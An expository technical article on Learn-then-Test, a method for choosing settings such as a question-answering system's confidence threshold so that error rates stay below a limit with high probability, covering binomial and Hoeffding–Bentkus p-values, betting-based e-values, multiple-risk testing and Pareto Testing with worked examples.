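# Learn-then-Test: controlling the risk of generated answers with finite-sample hypothesis tests

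## What Learn-then-Test promises

Learn-then-Test is a statistical method for choosing a machine-learning system's settings after training. The user specifies a type of error and its highest acceptable rate, and the method searches for settings that keep the error rate below that limit with high probability. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates, Emmanuel Candès, Michael Jordan and Lihua Lei introduced it in 2021.

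A company's question-answering system might attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to every answer. If the score reaches a threshold, the user sees the answer; otherwise the system replies that it does not know. The company wants at most 10% of the answers that users see to be wrong. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, write this error rate as Pr(E = 1 | S(λ) = 1), where λ is the threshold, S(λ) = 1 means that the score reaches it, and E = 1 means that the answer is wrong. This rate, called the selective error for short, excludes questions that the system declines to answer.

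The company cannot set the threshold from the score alone, because right and wrong answers overlap in confidence and even a high-scoring answer can be wrong. It can instead grade the system's answers to some validation questions and see which threshold works. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses a typical method. It takes the lowest threshold above which answers reach the target accuracy of 75% on the validation set, then applies that threshold unchanged to the test set. Choosing the lowest such threshold lets the system answer the most questions.

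### Why the best-looking threshold gives no assurance

Suppose that at some threshold the true selective error is 12%, which is too high, and that 200 validation answers clear it. On average 24 of those answers will be wrong. But the count varies from sample to sample, and a little more than one time in five it will be 20 or fewer, so that the threshold appears to meet the 10% limit. That is the chance of being fooled by one threshold. The recipe scans many of them and keeps the most permissive one that passes, so every unsafe threshold on the list gets its own chance to look good. (Neighbouring thresholds share most of their answers, so their luck is far from independent, but a longer list can still only add chances to go wrong.)

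Even when the selective error rises smoothly as the threshold falls, the recipe puts the company at or past its 10% limit about half the time. At the threshold where the true error is exactly 10%, the observed error is at or below 10% in about half of all validation sets, and in those cases the recipe picks that threshold or a lower one. A larger validation set makes the overshoot smaller but not much rarer.

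A small safety margin does not fix this. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) examine a rule that picks the most permissive threshold that keeps the number of wrong answers at least one below the limit. With 200 shown answers and a 10% limit, the rule allows 19 errors instead of 20. They construct an exact example with independent draws in which the rule's error rate still exceeds the limit, even when averaged over both validation sets and test questions.

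### The objects and the guarantee

Learn-then-Test takes a trained model and, without changing its weights, chooses a setting λ, the adjustable value or group of values that determines how the model's raw output becomes what the user sees. In the running case, λ is the confidence threshold. The method chooses λ using a calibration set of n graded examples not used in training. The loss is the error on one example, usually a number between 0 and 1; here it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk R(λ) is the average loss over the whole population of inputs or, for the selective error, over the inputs whose answers the system shows. R(λ) is fixed but unknown. The company sees only the average loss on its calibration set, which would have been different with other examples.

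The user supplies two numbers. The risk limit α is the highest acceptable risk, 0.10 in the example. The failure probability δ is the chance, over the draw of the calibration set, that the procedure certifies a setting whose risk exceeds α. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) suggests 10% as a representative value for δ.

The remaining two objects, the null hypothesis and the p-value, come from hypothesis testing. For each setting λ, the null hypothesis is that the setting is unsafe, meaning R(λ) > α. The method treats a setting as unsafe until the data provide strong enough evidence against this hypothesis. The p-value is computed from the calibration set, and smaller values are stronger evidence. If the null hypothesis is true, the p-value has probability at most u of being u or less, for any u between 0 and 1. An unsafe setting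 therefore produces a p-value of 0.05 or less in at most 5% of calibration sets.

Write λ̂ for the setting that the procedure returns. The guarantee is

P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

This inequality involves two probabilities. *COIN* (2025), a method for selective question answering, has a guarantee of the same kind with both written out, one inside the other. The inner probability, R(λ̂), is taken over future questions. It is the share of wrong answers among all those the system would show with the threshold held fixed. The outer probability is taken over calibration sets. If 1,000 companies each drew a calibration set from the same population and ran the procedure with δ = 0.05, then on average no more than 50 of them would deploy a threshold whose selective error exceeds 10%. A company can't tell from its calibration data whether it is one of them, and the inequality doesn't limit how far above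 10% their error may be.

This makes the guarantee hard to check from outside. *ThinkJev* (2026) reports that Learn-then-Test chose a threshold for the language model Qwen3.8-27B under a 10% error limit, and the error on test decisions was 10.5% (interval 9.5% to 11.7%). The interval contains the limit, and δ allows for an occasional unlucky calibration set. *ThinkJev* still records the result as a violation by its own criterion, which seems the right way to report it, though one result is weak evidence against the method.

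Learn-then-Test does not guarantee that the chosen setting is optimal or that it performs equally well across conditions, as Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) point out in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*. A company can meet its 10% limit overall and still be wrong far more often on one kind of question.

### What has to be true

The calibration examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution as future inputs. If a company calibrates its system on trivia questions, the guarantee doesn't cover questions about tax law. The model's training data can come from any distribution. Bates and colleagues make this point about the direct predecessor of Learn-then-Test, and it applies to Learn-then-Test too because both methods treat the model as given.

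The user must also fix the settings beforehand. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest a fine grid for a continuous setting, such as 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. Any search method may produce the list of settings, provided that it uses separate data. The user must also choose δ in advance, and Farzaneh and Simeone note that an ordinary p-value test is valid only if the user chose the level before seeing the data. Lin and Dong require that the rule for what counts as a correct answer also be set before calibration starts and stay the same afterwards.

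Learn-then-Test assumes nothing about the model or the shape of the data distribution. The model may be badly trained, and its confidence scores may be meaningless. With suitable p-values, the guarantee holds at the actual size of the calibration set, not only in the limit of infinite data, though the most common p-values require a loss with a known upper bound. A poor model does make the method less useful. If the scores were random noise and the system were wrong on 30% of questions, every threshold would leave the selective error at 30%, and the company could not meet a 10% limit however many examples it graded.

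### The procedure in outline

Farzaneh and Simeone illustrate the three steps with a small example. They use 12 versions of a classifier for pictures of clothing, which differ in how much image detail they retain and how strongly training kept their coefficients small. The risk limit is 20%, δ is 0.2, and the calibration set has 10,000 images.

The first step assigns a null hypothesis to each setting, here that this version misclassifies more than 20% of images. The second step computes a p-value for each hypothesis from the version's errors on the calibration images. Four versions have error rates of almost 30%, and four others are just over the limit, at 20.1% or 20.2%. All eight have a p-value of 1. The remaining four have error rates of about 16% and p-values below 10⁻¹².

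The third step rejects null hypotheses after correcting for multiple testing. Without a correction, the chance of at least one false rejection grows with the number of tests. Farzaneh and Simeone give the example of 50 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of error, for which the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%. In the clothing case they use the simplest correction and compare each p-value with 0.2/12, or about 0.017, instead of 0.2. The four versions with error rates of about 16% pass.

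A setting is certified if the procedure rejects its null hypothesis after the correction. An unsafe setting can be certified only if the procedure rejects a true null hypothesis, and the correction keeps the probability of even one such rejection at or below δ. This bound covers all the certified settings at once, so the user may choose among them by any criterion, even one that reuses the calibration data. The question-answering company would probably choose the certified threshold that lets it answer the most questions. Farzaneh and Simeone choose the version with the lowest calibration error.

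They also compare this procedure with choosing the version that has the lowest calibration error, over 100 random splits of the data. The lowest-error choice exceeded the 20% limit in 53% of runs, and Learn-then-Test exceeded it in 3%. The theory predicts that Learn-then-Test will exceed the limit less often, but a gap this large is hard to reconcile with the run just described. In that run, both rules pick the same version, and its error is so far below the limit that the rules would agree in practically every split of that size. The 53% must come from harsher conditions, perhaps much smaller calibration sets, so it is better read as an example of what can go wrong than as a typical rate.

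### When nothing passes

The procedure may certify no setting. The guarantee then holds trivially because there is no certified setting to deploy, and the question-answering system would have to decline every question. An empty result may mean that every setting is unsafe, or that the calibration set was too small to show that a safe one is safe. Validity alone is a poor measure of such a method because a procedure that never certified anything would always be valid.

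*ThinkJev* reports experiments in which Learn-then-Test could not certify a threshold at some of the limits tried. A component called System 1 answers only the decisions that clear the threshold. With the model Qwen3.5-27B and a 5% limit, Learn-then-Test found a threshold that let 24.5% of test decisions through, with an error rate of 3.9%. At a 1% limit, it certified no threshold. With the related model Qwen3.5-9B, it certified a threshold only at 10%, the loosest of the four limits tried.

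*ThinkJev* counts groups of decisions as its sample size, and at a 1% limit about 300 accepted groups must be free of errors before the test can pass. If a setting's true error rate were 1%, the probability of 300 error-free groups in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. With noticeably fewer groups, an error-free record would be too likely to occur by luck. Testing also starts at the strictest threshold and stops at the first failure, so if the model's most confident answers already contain errors, it stops before certifying anything.

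### Where the method came from

The two-layered form of the guarantee dates back at least to the 1940s, when statisticians developed tolerance regions, which contain a desired fraction of a population with high probability. Bates and colleagues give the example of a region that contains 90% of future points with probability 99%, where the 99% refers to the random draw of the data used to build the region. In the notation used here, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.01, and each point outside the region has a loss of 1.

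Learn-then-Test also descends from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed between 1996 and 1999. Split conformal prediction, now the most widely used version, followed in 2002. Angelopoulos and Bates explain it with an image classifier that assigns a probability to each possible class. Each of n calibration images gets a score, one minus the probability assigned to its true class. The threshold q̂ is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest; with 500 images and α = 0.1, it is the 451st smallest. For a new image, the method outputs every class with a probability of at least 1 − q̂. This set contains the true class with probability at least 1 − α and, if no scores tie, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), because the new image's score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. This probability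 is an average over calibration sets and new images, so it is not guaranteed for the particular calibration set the user drew.

Risk-controlling prediction sets, which Bates and colleagues published in 2021, are the immediate predecessor of Learn-then-Test. They keep the tolerance-region form of the guarantee and extend it from missed points to many other losses. The method requires the setting λ to be a single number, with larger values giving larger prediction sets. It also requires that the loss never increase as the set grows, which makes the risk monotone. For each λ, the method computes an upper confidence bound that the true risk exceeds with probability at most δ. It then picks the smallest λ for which the bound is below α at that value and all larger ones.

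Because the risk is monotone, the method is safe without any correction for testing many settings. Let λ* be the value at which the risk equals α. All unsafe settings lie below λ*, and the method can reach one only if the bound at λ* is too low. This is a single event at a fixed setting, and its probability is at most δ. If the risk could fall and rise again, errors in the bound at many different settings could lead to an unsafe choice, and this argument would no longer hold.

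The selective error can rise as the threshold rises. If ten answers clear the threshold and one is wrong, the error rate is 10%. A slightly higher threshold might exclude two of the correct answers, which would raise the rate to one in eight, or 12.5%, even though the system has become more cautious. Angelopoulos and Bates give this lack of monotonicity as the reason selective accuracy needs Learn-then-Test. Because it tests each setting separately and corrects for the number of settings, it works however the risk changes between them, and a setting may consist of several values at once.

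*Learn then Test* appeared as a preprint by five authors in 2021. Jordan presented the method in a talk of the same name at a workshop on distribution-free uncertainty quantification at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning. The journal version (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the *Annals of Applied Statistics*, with worked examples from computer vision and tabular medical data.

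## Testing a single setting

The second step of Learn-then-Test uses graded examples to compute a p-value for the hypothesis that one setting is unsafe. The formula depends on the loss. If every answer is either right or wrong, the p-value is an exact probability that can be computed in a spreadsheet. If the loss can also lie between 0 and 1, as when a grader records the share of an answer's statements that are false, the user has to use an upper bound on that probability, and some bounds are much tighter than others.

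### Right-or-wrong answers

In a hypothetical example, a company's question-answering system shows 600 answers to graded questions at a confidence threshold of 0.7, and 47 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 7.8%, and the company wants to know whether the true rate is at most 10%. The p-value measures how likely 47 or fewer errors would be if the true rate were above 10%.

If the true error rate is R and the examples are independent, the number of errors S among n answers follows the binomial distribution Bin(n, R), like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability R. The null hypothesis covers every rate above α, but the borderline rate R = α is the hardest to rule out. To see why, give each answer a random number between 0 and 1 and count the answer as wrong if its number is below R. Raising R can turn right answers into wrong ones but never the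 reverse, so a small count of errors becomes less likely as R grows. A p-value computed at R = α therefore covers all the worse rates too:

p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ S) = Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, with j running from 0 to S.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j answers out of n. For 47 errors in 600 answers and α = 0.10, p is about 0.041. A threshold with a true error rate above 10% would produce 47 errors or fewer at most 4.1% of the time. At δ = 0.10, a test of this threshold alone rejects the null hypothesis.

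The same test would have passed a threshold with up to 50 errors, an observed rate of 8.3%. Comparing the observed rate directly with the limit would have allowed 60. Because errors come in whole numbers, a threshold with a true error rate of exactly 10% passes about 9.6% of the time, which is slightly below δ.

Comparing an upper confidence bound with α gives the same result. Let R⁺ be the error rate at which the probability of S or fewer errors is exactly δ, so that P(Bin(n, R⁺) ≤ S) = δ. This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934, and the true rate exceeds it in at most a share δ of calibration sets. The p-value is the same probability computed at α instead of R⁺. Because this probability falls as the rate rises, p ≤ δ exactly when R⁺ ≤ α, so the test passes exactly when the bound is no higher than α. For 47 errors in 600 answers, the bound is 9.4%.

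Bates and colleagues prove in general that any limit on the chance of a low average loss yields both a p-value and an upper confidence bound. The bounds they collected for prediction sets therefore apply directly to Learn-then-Test.

### Only answered questions count

The 600 answers in the example come from 1,000 graded questions, of which the system declined 400. The selective error is the error rate among shown answers, so Angelopoulos and colleagues take both the error count and the sample size from the answered questions only. The number of answered questions, m, is random, but the p-value is valid for any m. Given m, the answers are independent draws from the population of answers that clear the threshold, and each is wrong with probability R, the selective error. The error count therefore follows a Bin(m, R) distribution.

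At five thresholds, with α = δ = 0.10, the invented data give these results:

| Threshold | Answers shown | Errors | Observed error | Exact p-value | Upper bound R⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 0.00009 | 5.9% |
| 0.8 | 450 | 27 | 6.0% | 0.0018 | 7.7% |
| 0.7 | 600 | 47 | 7.8% | 0.041 | 9.4% |
| 0.6 | 750 | 71 | 9.5% | 0.34 | 11.0% |
| 0.5 | 900 | 108 | 12.0% | 0.98 | 13.5% |

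Each of the three strictest thresholds would pass if tested alone, but the company must correct for testing all five before it can certify any of them. The threshold of 0.6 fails by a wide margin even though its observed error is below the limit, because an unsafe threshold could easily have an observed error that low.

A stricter threshold usually lowers the error rate but also shrinks the sample. If a very strict threshold accepted only 25 answers and one was wrong, the observed error would be 4%, the same as at a threshold of 0.9, but the p-value would be 0.27. In an image-classification experiment with 5,000 calibration images, Angelopoulos and colleagues exclude thresholds that accept fewer than 25 images. With their limits of α = 0.15 and δ = 0.10, a threshold that accepts 25 images can pass only if at most one is wrong, so the excluded thresholds had little chance of passing anyway.

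Counting declined questions as correct would test a different risk. At the threshold of 0.6, the system gives 71 wrong answers to 1,000 questions, or 7.1%, and the p-value for a 10% limit on that rate is below 0.001. But the observed error rate among the answers users receive is 9.5%. Either risk can be sensible to limit, and the company has to choose between them before it calibrates.

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) use the same binomial p-value in *Conformal Language Modeling* for a system that samples several answers to each prompt. Their loss is 1 if none of the answers is acceptable and 0 otherwise, so n is the total number of calibration prompts.

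### The smallest calibration set that can pass

If the calibration set contains no errors at all, the binomial sum has a single term and p = (1 − α)ⁿ. This is at most δ when

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

At δ = 5%, the minimum is 59 examples for a 5% limit, 299 for a 1% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, the minimum is about 3/α for small limits, which is why *ThinkJev* needed about 300 error-free groups at a 1% limit. The company in the example, with α = δ = 0.10, needs at least 22 shown answers.

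No test can get below these numbers without further assumptions about the losses. If the true error rate is just above α, a sample of size n contains no errors with probability close to (1 − α)ⁿ. Any test that certifies a setting based on an error-free sample will certify an unsafe setting at least that often.

At α = δ = 5%, the minimum of 59 shown answers is also a poor target for planning. A threshold that lets through half the questions requires about 118 graded questions to yield 59 shown answers. A single error raises the requirement from 59 to 93, and a second raises it to 124. Even a system with a true error rate of 2.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting 59 answers right in a row.

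Bates and colleagues suggest about 1,000 examples for a 10% limit, a few thousand for a 1% limit and about 10,000 for a 0.1% limit, so that the upper bound comes within 10% of the true risk. For right-or-wrong losses, 10,000 looks like too few for a 0.1% limit. Ten errors in 10,000 answers give an observed rate of 0.1%, but the Clopper–Pearson bound at δ = 0.10 is 0.15%, about 50% higher.

### Losses between 0 and 1

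Suppose the grader scores each answer by the share of its statements that are false, so one false statement in four gives a loss of 0.25. The total loss no longer follows a binomial distribution, and its distribution is unknown. Whatever the distribution, a concentration inequality limits the probability that the average of n independent losses falls far below its true mean, as long as the losses stay between known bounds.

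The loss needs bounds because a calibration set can miss rare, very large losses. If one answer in 10,000 has a loss of one million, such answers add 100 to the average loss, but about 90% of calibration sets of 1,000 examples would contain none of them. Bates and colleagues show that no useful finite-sample upper bound on the average loss exists without an upper limit on the loss or some other restriction.

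The simplest inequality is Hoeffding's. With R̂ for the average loss on the calibration set, it gives

p = exp(−2n(α − R̂)²) if R̂ is below α, and p = 1 otherwise.

For the 47 errors in 600 answers, the formula gives a p-value of 0.57, while the exact p-value is 0.041. The formula's value is so much larger because it allows for losses that vary as much as any losses between 0 and 1 can, with half of them 0 and half of them 1. Losses that average 10% can't vary that much, since most of them must be small.

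Hoeffding's 1963 paper also contains a sharper version, which does use the size of the average:

p = exp(−n h(R̂, α)) for R̂ below α, where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

It gives 0.19 for the same data. Vidmantas Bentkus proved another inequality in 2004, according to which right-or-wrong losses are the worst case up to a constant factor of e, about 2.72. Angelopoulos and colleagues take whichever of the two is smaller and call the result the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value:

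p = min{ exp(−n h(min(R̂, α), α)), e · P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉) }.

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ round the total loss up to a whole number. In the example, the second term is smaller, at 2.72 × 0.041, or 0.11.

The factor e allows for an unknown loss distribution. It is unnecessary for right-or-wrong losses, because the error count is then exactly binomial. In this example, the threshold of 0.7 fails at δ = 0.10 with the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value of 0.11 but passes with the exact binomial test. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore omit the factor when they control selective error.

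When the total loss is zero, the sharper Hoeffding term equals (1 − α)ⁿ, so the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value has the same minimum sample sizes as the exact test. The simple Hoeffding p-value needs far more examples. At δ = 5%, it needs 600 loss-free examples for a 5% limit, 14,979 for a 1% limit and about 1.5 million for a 0.1% limit.

### Using the variance

The Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value is nearly tight when most losses are 0 or 1, but it can be very loose when they cluster around a value in between. In the extreme case where each of 600 answers has a loss of exactly 0.08, the p-value for a 10% limit is 0.15, even though the losses don't vary at all. The formula uses only the average and the sample size, so it gives the same p-value for these identical losses as for 600 zeros and ones with the same average.

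Bernstein's inequality takes the variance σ² of the losses into account. With Δ for the gap α − R̂, when that gap is positive, it gives

p = exp(−nΔ² / (2σ² + 2Δ/3)).

A small variance makes this p-value much smaller than Hoeffding's, but σ² is unknown and has to be estimated. Farzaneh and Simeone suggest using the variance observed in the calibration set, citing an empirical Bernstein inequality. Simply substituting the observed variance into the formula above does not give a valid p-value. With 40 error-free answers and α = 5%, the observed variance is zero and the formula gives e⁻³, or 0.0498, so the setting would pass at δ = 5%. But a system with a true error rate of 5% produces 40 right answers in a row 12.9% of the time, which is more often than δ allows.

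A proper empirical Bernstein bound adds a term for the uncertainty in the variance. Bates and colleagues give the version that Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil proved in 2009:

R⁺ = R̂ + σ̂ √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where σ̂ is the observed standard deviation. The last term remains even when σ̂ is zero. For the 600 losses of 0.08, the bound at δ = 0.10 is 9.2%, and the setting passes. For the 47 errors in 600 answers it is 11.7%, against 9.4% for the exact bound. The extra term also hurts small samples: at α = δ = 5%, an error-free calibration set needs 174 examples instead of 59.

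A normal approximation has no finite-sample guarantee, although it also uses the observed variance and gives narrower bounds. Bates and colleagues found in simulations that the true risk can exceed the bound too often, especially when the risk is small. In the extreme case where the sample contains no errors, the observed standard deviation is zero, so the upper bound is zero too, even after only a handful of examples.

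### Evidence by betting

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, found a way to adapt to the variance without a separate correction term. Imagine a bettor who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the setting is safe. Before seeing the loss Lᵢ on the next graded example, the bettor chooses a stake νᵢ, using only the earlier losses. The capital after n examples is

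Wₙ = (1 + ν₁(α − L₁)) × (1 + ν₂(α − L₂)) × … × (1 + νₙ(α − Lₙ)).

A loss below α increases the capital and a loss above α reduces it. The stake must lie between 0 and 1/(1 − α), so that even a loss of 1 cannot push the capital below zero.

If the setting is unsafe, the average loss is above α and no betting strategy can make the capital grow on average, so its expected value stays at or below 1. This makes Wₙ an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. At δ = 0.10, the test rejects the null hypothesis if the capital reaches 10. The reciprocal of an e-value is also a valid p-value, so the rest of Learn-then-Test stays the same.

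With α = 0.10 and a constant stake of 1, each right answer multiplies the capital by 1.1, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.1, a loss that takes about 24 right answers to recover. Twenty-five right answers in a row bring the capital to 10.8, which is enough to pass. With the largest permitted stake, the capital would reach 10 after 22 right answers, the same minimum as the exact test, but a single wrong answer would reduce it to zero.

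The stakes are what let the method adapt. Bates and colleagues use

νᵢ = min{1, √(2 ln(1/δ) / (n σ̂²ᵢ₋₁))},

where σ̂²ᵢ₋₁ is an estimate of the variance from the losses seen so far. The bettor starts cautiously and raises the stakes if the losses turn out to vary little. For the 600 losses of exactly 0.08, even a constant stake of 1 multiplies the capital by 1.02 each time and ends above 140,000. The Hoeffding–Bentkus test could not certify that setting.

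The older Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of the betting framework, as Waudby-Smith and Ramdas note in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023). They explain that these intervals are looser because they correspond to games with unfavorable odds, where the bettor's capital is expected to shrink even when the true risk is exactly α, while the odds in their own game are fair at that risk.

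Betting is less useful for right-or-wrong losses. At the threshold of 0.7, the best constant stake in hindsight is about 0.24, which turns a starting capital of 1 into only 5.4. The reciprocal is 0.19, the same as the sharper Hoeffding p-value and well above the exact p-value of 0.041.

Bates and colleagues compared the bounds on simulated losses rather than language models' answers, using a million samples for each combination of loss distribution, sample size and δ. The betting bound was the tightest for every continuous loss distribution they tried. For right-or-wrong losses, it was close to the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which was tighter more often, particularly at small risks or small δ. They recommend the exact binomial bound for right-or-wrong losses and the betting bound for other bounded losses, which is consistent with the worked cases above. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple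 Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) also describes the betting bound as typically the tightest with proven finite-sample validity, but notes that it holds at one fixed setting, not at all settings simultaneously.

With betting, the company can also grade its answers one at a time and stop as soon as the capital reaches 1/δ, because Ville's inequality holds at every stopping point. This would be invalid with the exact binomial p-value, since each new look at the data gives an unsafe setting another chance to pass. Farzaneh and Simeone add that an e-value lets the user choose δ after seeing the data, but the guarantee is then weaker, because the ratio of the false-certification probability to the chosen δ is at most 1 only on average.

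An ordinary p-value does not provide these freedoms. Farzaneh and Simeone describe formulas that convert a p-value into an e-value, and a common choice is 1/(2√p). This formula turns the p-value of 0.041 into an e-value of about 2.5, far below the 10 that the test requires. A company that wants to stop grading early therefore does better to bet from the first answer than to convert its p-value afterwards.

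## Settings with several parameters and several risks

A system that may decline to answer can often meet its error limit by declining nearly everything. Suppose the question-answering company therefore requires the system to decline at most 45% of all questions, while still allowing at most 10% of shown answers to be wrong. A threshold is now unsafe if it breaks either limit.

### The largest p-value decides

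Angelopoulos and colleagues compute a p-value for each risk separately and keep the largest. With m risks R₁, …, Rₘ and limits α₁, …, αₘ, the null hypothesis for a setting λ is that at least one risk exceeds its limit. The combined p-value is

p(λ) = max{p₁(λ), …, pₘ(λ)}.

If the null hypothesis is true, some risk Rₖ exceeds its limit. The largest p-value can be u or less only if pₖ is also u or less, which happens with probability at most u because pₖ is a valid p-value. This holds even if the p-values are dependent, so the company can compute all of them from the same graded questions.

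The invented data from 1,000 graded questions now give these results:

| Threshold | Questions declined | p-value, error limit | p-value, declining limit | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 700 | 0.00009 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 550 | 0.0018 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 400 | 0.041 | 0.0008 | 0.041 |
| 0.6 | 250 | 0.34 | below 0.0001 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.98 | below 0.0001 | 0.98 |

At δ = 0.10, only the threshold of 0.7 would pass if tested alone. The company doesn't have to divide δ between the two risks, because a threshold must pass both tests, so passing one test by chance isn't enough to certify a threshold that exceeds the other risk's limit. The company still needs the usual correction for testing several thresholds.

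Extra risks make it harder to certify a safe setting. If a safe setting passes each of three independent tests with probability 80%, it passes all three about half the time. Farzaneh and Simeone note that the combined p-value can be conservative, and that a user working with e-values keeps the smallest one across the risks.

They also show that a setting chosen by testing only one risk can violate the limit on another. In their example, a wireless base station must keep average delays below 10 ms for one class of users and below 12 ms for another. When they tested only the first limit, the chosen setting exceeded the second in 83% of 100 calibration splits. When they tested only the second, it exceeded the first in 87%.

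### Two thresholds with a known direction

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the rule on an image classifier that first checks whether an image resembles its training data. If an outlier score reaches the threshold λ₁, the system rejects the image. Otherwise it outputs a set of possible classes, and a higher λ₂ makes the set larger. They allowed the system to reject at most 5% of ordinary images and to miss the true class in at most 1% of the images it accepted, with δ = 0.10. Each threshold had 1,001 possible values, giving just over a million pairs. The calibration set had 8,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes.

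The safe direction of each threshold is known here. Raising λ₁ rejects fewer ordinary images, and raising λ₂ for a fixed λ₁ misses fewer true classes. Angelopoulos and colleagues could therefore design a graph by hand that links neighbouring pairs of thresholds. Testing starts from safe pairs, which share δ among them, and whenever a pair passes, its share moves to its neighbours. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the graph procedure broke the limits 10% of the time, exactly the rate δ allows. Keeping the largest p-value therefore made the procedure hardly stricter than necessary in this case. The system also rejected more than 99% of 10,000 images from a different collection, ImageNet.

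All the outlier scores lay between 0.890 and 0.899, so only 9 of the grid's 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds would have fallen among them. The scores had to be rescaled to a wider range before the search could work.

### Too many candidates and no natural order

Each additional parameter multiplies the number of settings, so three parameters with 18, 20 and 18 values give 6,480 combinations. If the company divided δ = 0.10 equally among them, a setting would need a p-value of about 0.000015 or less to pass. With 600 shown answers and a 10% error limit, it could have at most 31 errors, compared with 50 if the company tested that setting alone.

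Fixed sequence testing avoids this problem. It tests the settings in an order chosen beforehand, each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. It can certify an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe setting in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. But the method needs an order that puts safe settings first, and the obvious order may not do that when there is a second risk. In the table above, the strictest threshold fails the declining limit and the most permissive fails the error limit, so a company that starts at either end stops immediately and never tests 0.7. With several parameters, there may be no obvious order, because one setting can be stricter than another on the first parameter and looser on the second.

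Angelopoulos and colleagues' solution, split fixed sequence testing, uses one part of the calibration data to learn an order for testing the settings. It takes a series of target values β between 0 and 1 and, for each, finds the setting whose p-values for all the risks are closest to β. The resulting path runs from settings that look safe on every risk to ones that look unsafe on every risk. The procedure then tests the settings in this order on the rest of the calibration data.

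They used it for a system that finds objects in photographs, outlines them and names them. One parameter determines which detected objects the system shows, another which pixels belong to each object, and a third how many possible class names it lists. Changing any one of them can change all three risks. The limits required the system, on average, to

- find and correctly name at least 50% of the objects in an image,
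- achieve an overlap of at least 50% between predicted and true outlines, measured as their shared area divided by their combined area, and
- include the right class name for at least 75% of the objects it shows.

The last limit is harder to meet than it looks, because any shown object that matches no real one counts as an error. The grid had 50 × 5 × 25 = 6,250 settings, and each of 1,000 random splits used 3,000 calibration images. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that the system met all three limits. The class-name risk came close to its limit while the other two stayed well inside theirs, because the researchers chose among the certified settings by first looking for the shortest lists of class names and only then improving the other two measures.

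### Pareto Testing

Usually the user also wants to optimize a quantity without setting a limit on it, such as the amount of computation. Split fixed sequence testing doesn't take this goal into account until testing is over. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) uses it to order the tests.

Their method relies on the idea of dominance. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The settings that no other setting dominates form the Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Pareto Testing has four steps:

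1. Split the calibration set at random into an optimization part and a testing part.
2. On the optimization part, estimate every risk and every unrestricted goal for each setting, and keep only the undominated settings.
3. Still on the optimization part, compute the largest p-value for each remaining setting, and order the settings from the smallest of these values to the largest.
4. On the testing part, compute the largest p-values afresh and run fixed sequence testing in that order. Among the certified settings, choose the one that does best on the unrestricted goal.

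Suppose the company varies its confidence threshold and the number of documents the model reads before answering. On the optimization part of the data, setting A has a 4% error rate and costs 9 cents per question, B has 6% and costs 5 cents, C has 7% and costs 6 cents, and D has 8% and costs 3 cents. Pareto Testing drops C, because B has a lower error rate and costs less, and tests A, B and D in that order. An order based on risk alone would put C before D. If C then failed its test by chance, the company would stop before testing D, the cheapest setting.

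The guarantee holds even if the optimization part gives a poor order, because fixed sequence testing is valid for any order chosen without the testing data. A poor order can make the company miss good settings, but it doesn't raise the failure probability. Splitting the data also leaves fewer examples for the tests, since those used to find the order can't count as evidence.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested the method on BERT-base, a 12-layer language model from 2018, with three ways to save computation. The model could ignore unimportant words, stop after an early layer, or run without some of its attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. A threshold controlled each of these, giving the 6,480 combinations mentioned above. The loss was 1 if the full model classified a text correctly and the reduced model did not, and 0 otherwise. Calibration sets ranged from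 3,400 to 10,000 examples.

With a 5% limit on this loss and δ = 0.10, the methods reduced the number of arithmetic operations by these factors, averaged over ten random splits:

| Task | Split fixed sequence testing | Graph testing on the whole grid | Pareto Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 2.38 | 2.89 | 3.00 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 1.99 | 4.45 | 4.82 |
| Question–answer pairs (QNLI) | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
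| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 2.15 | 2.16 | 2.18 |

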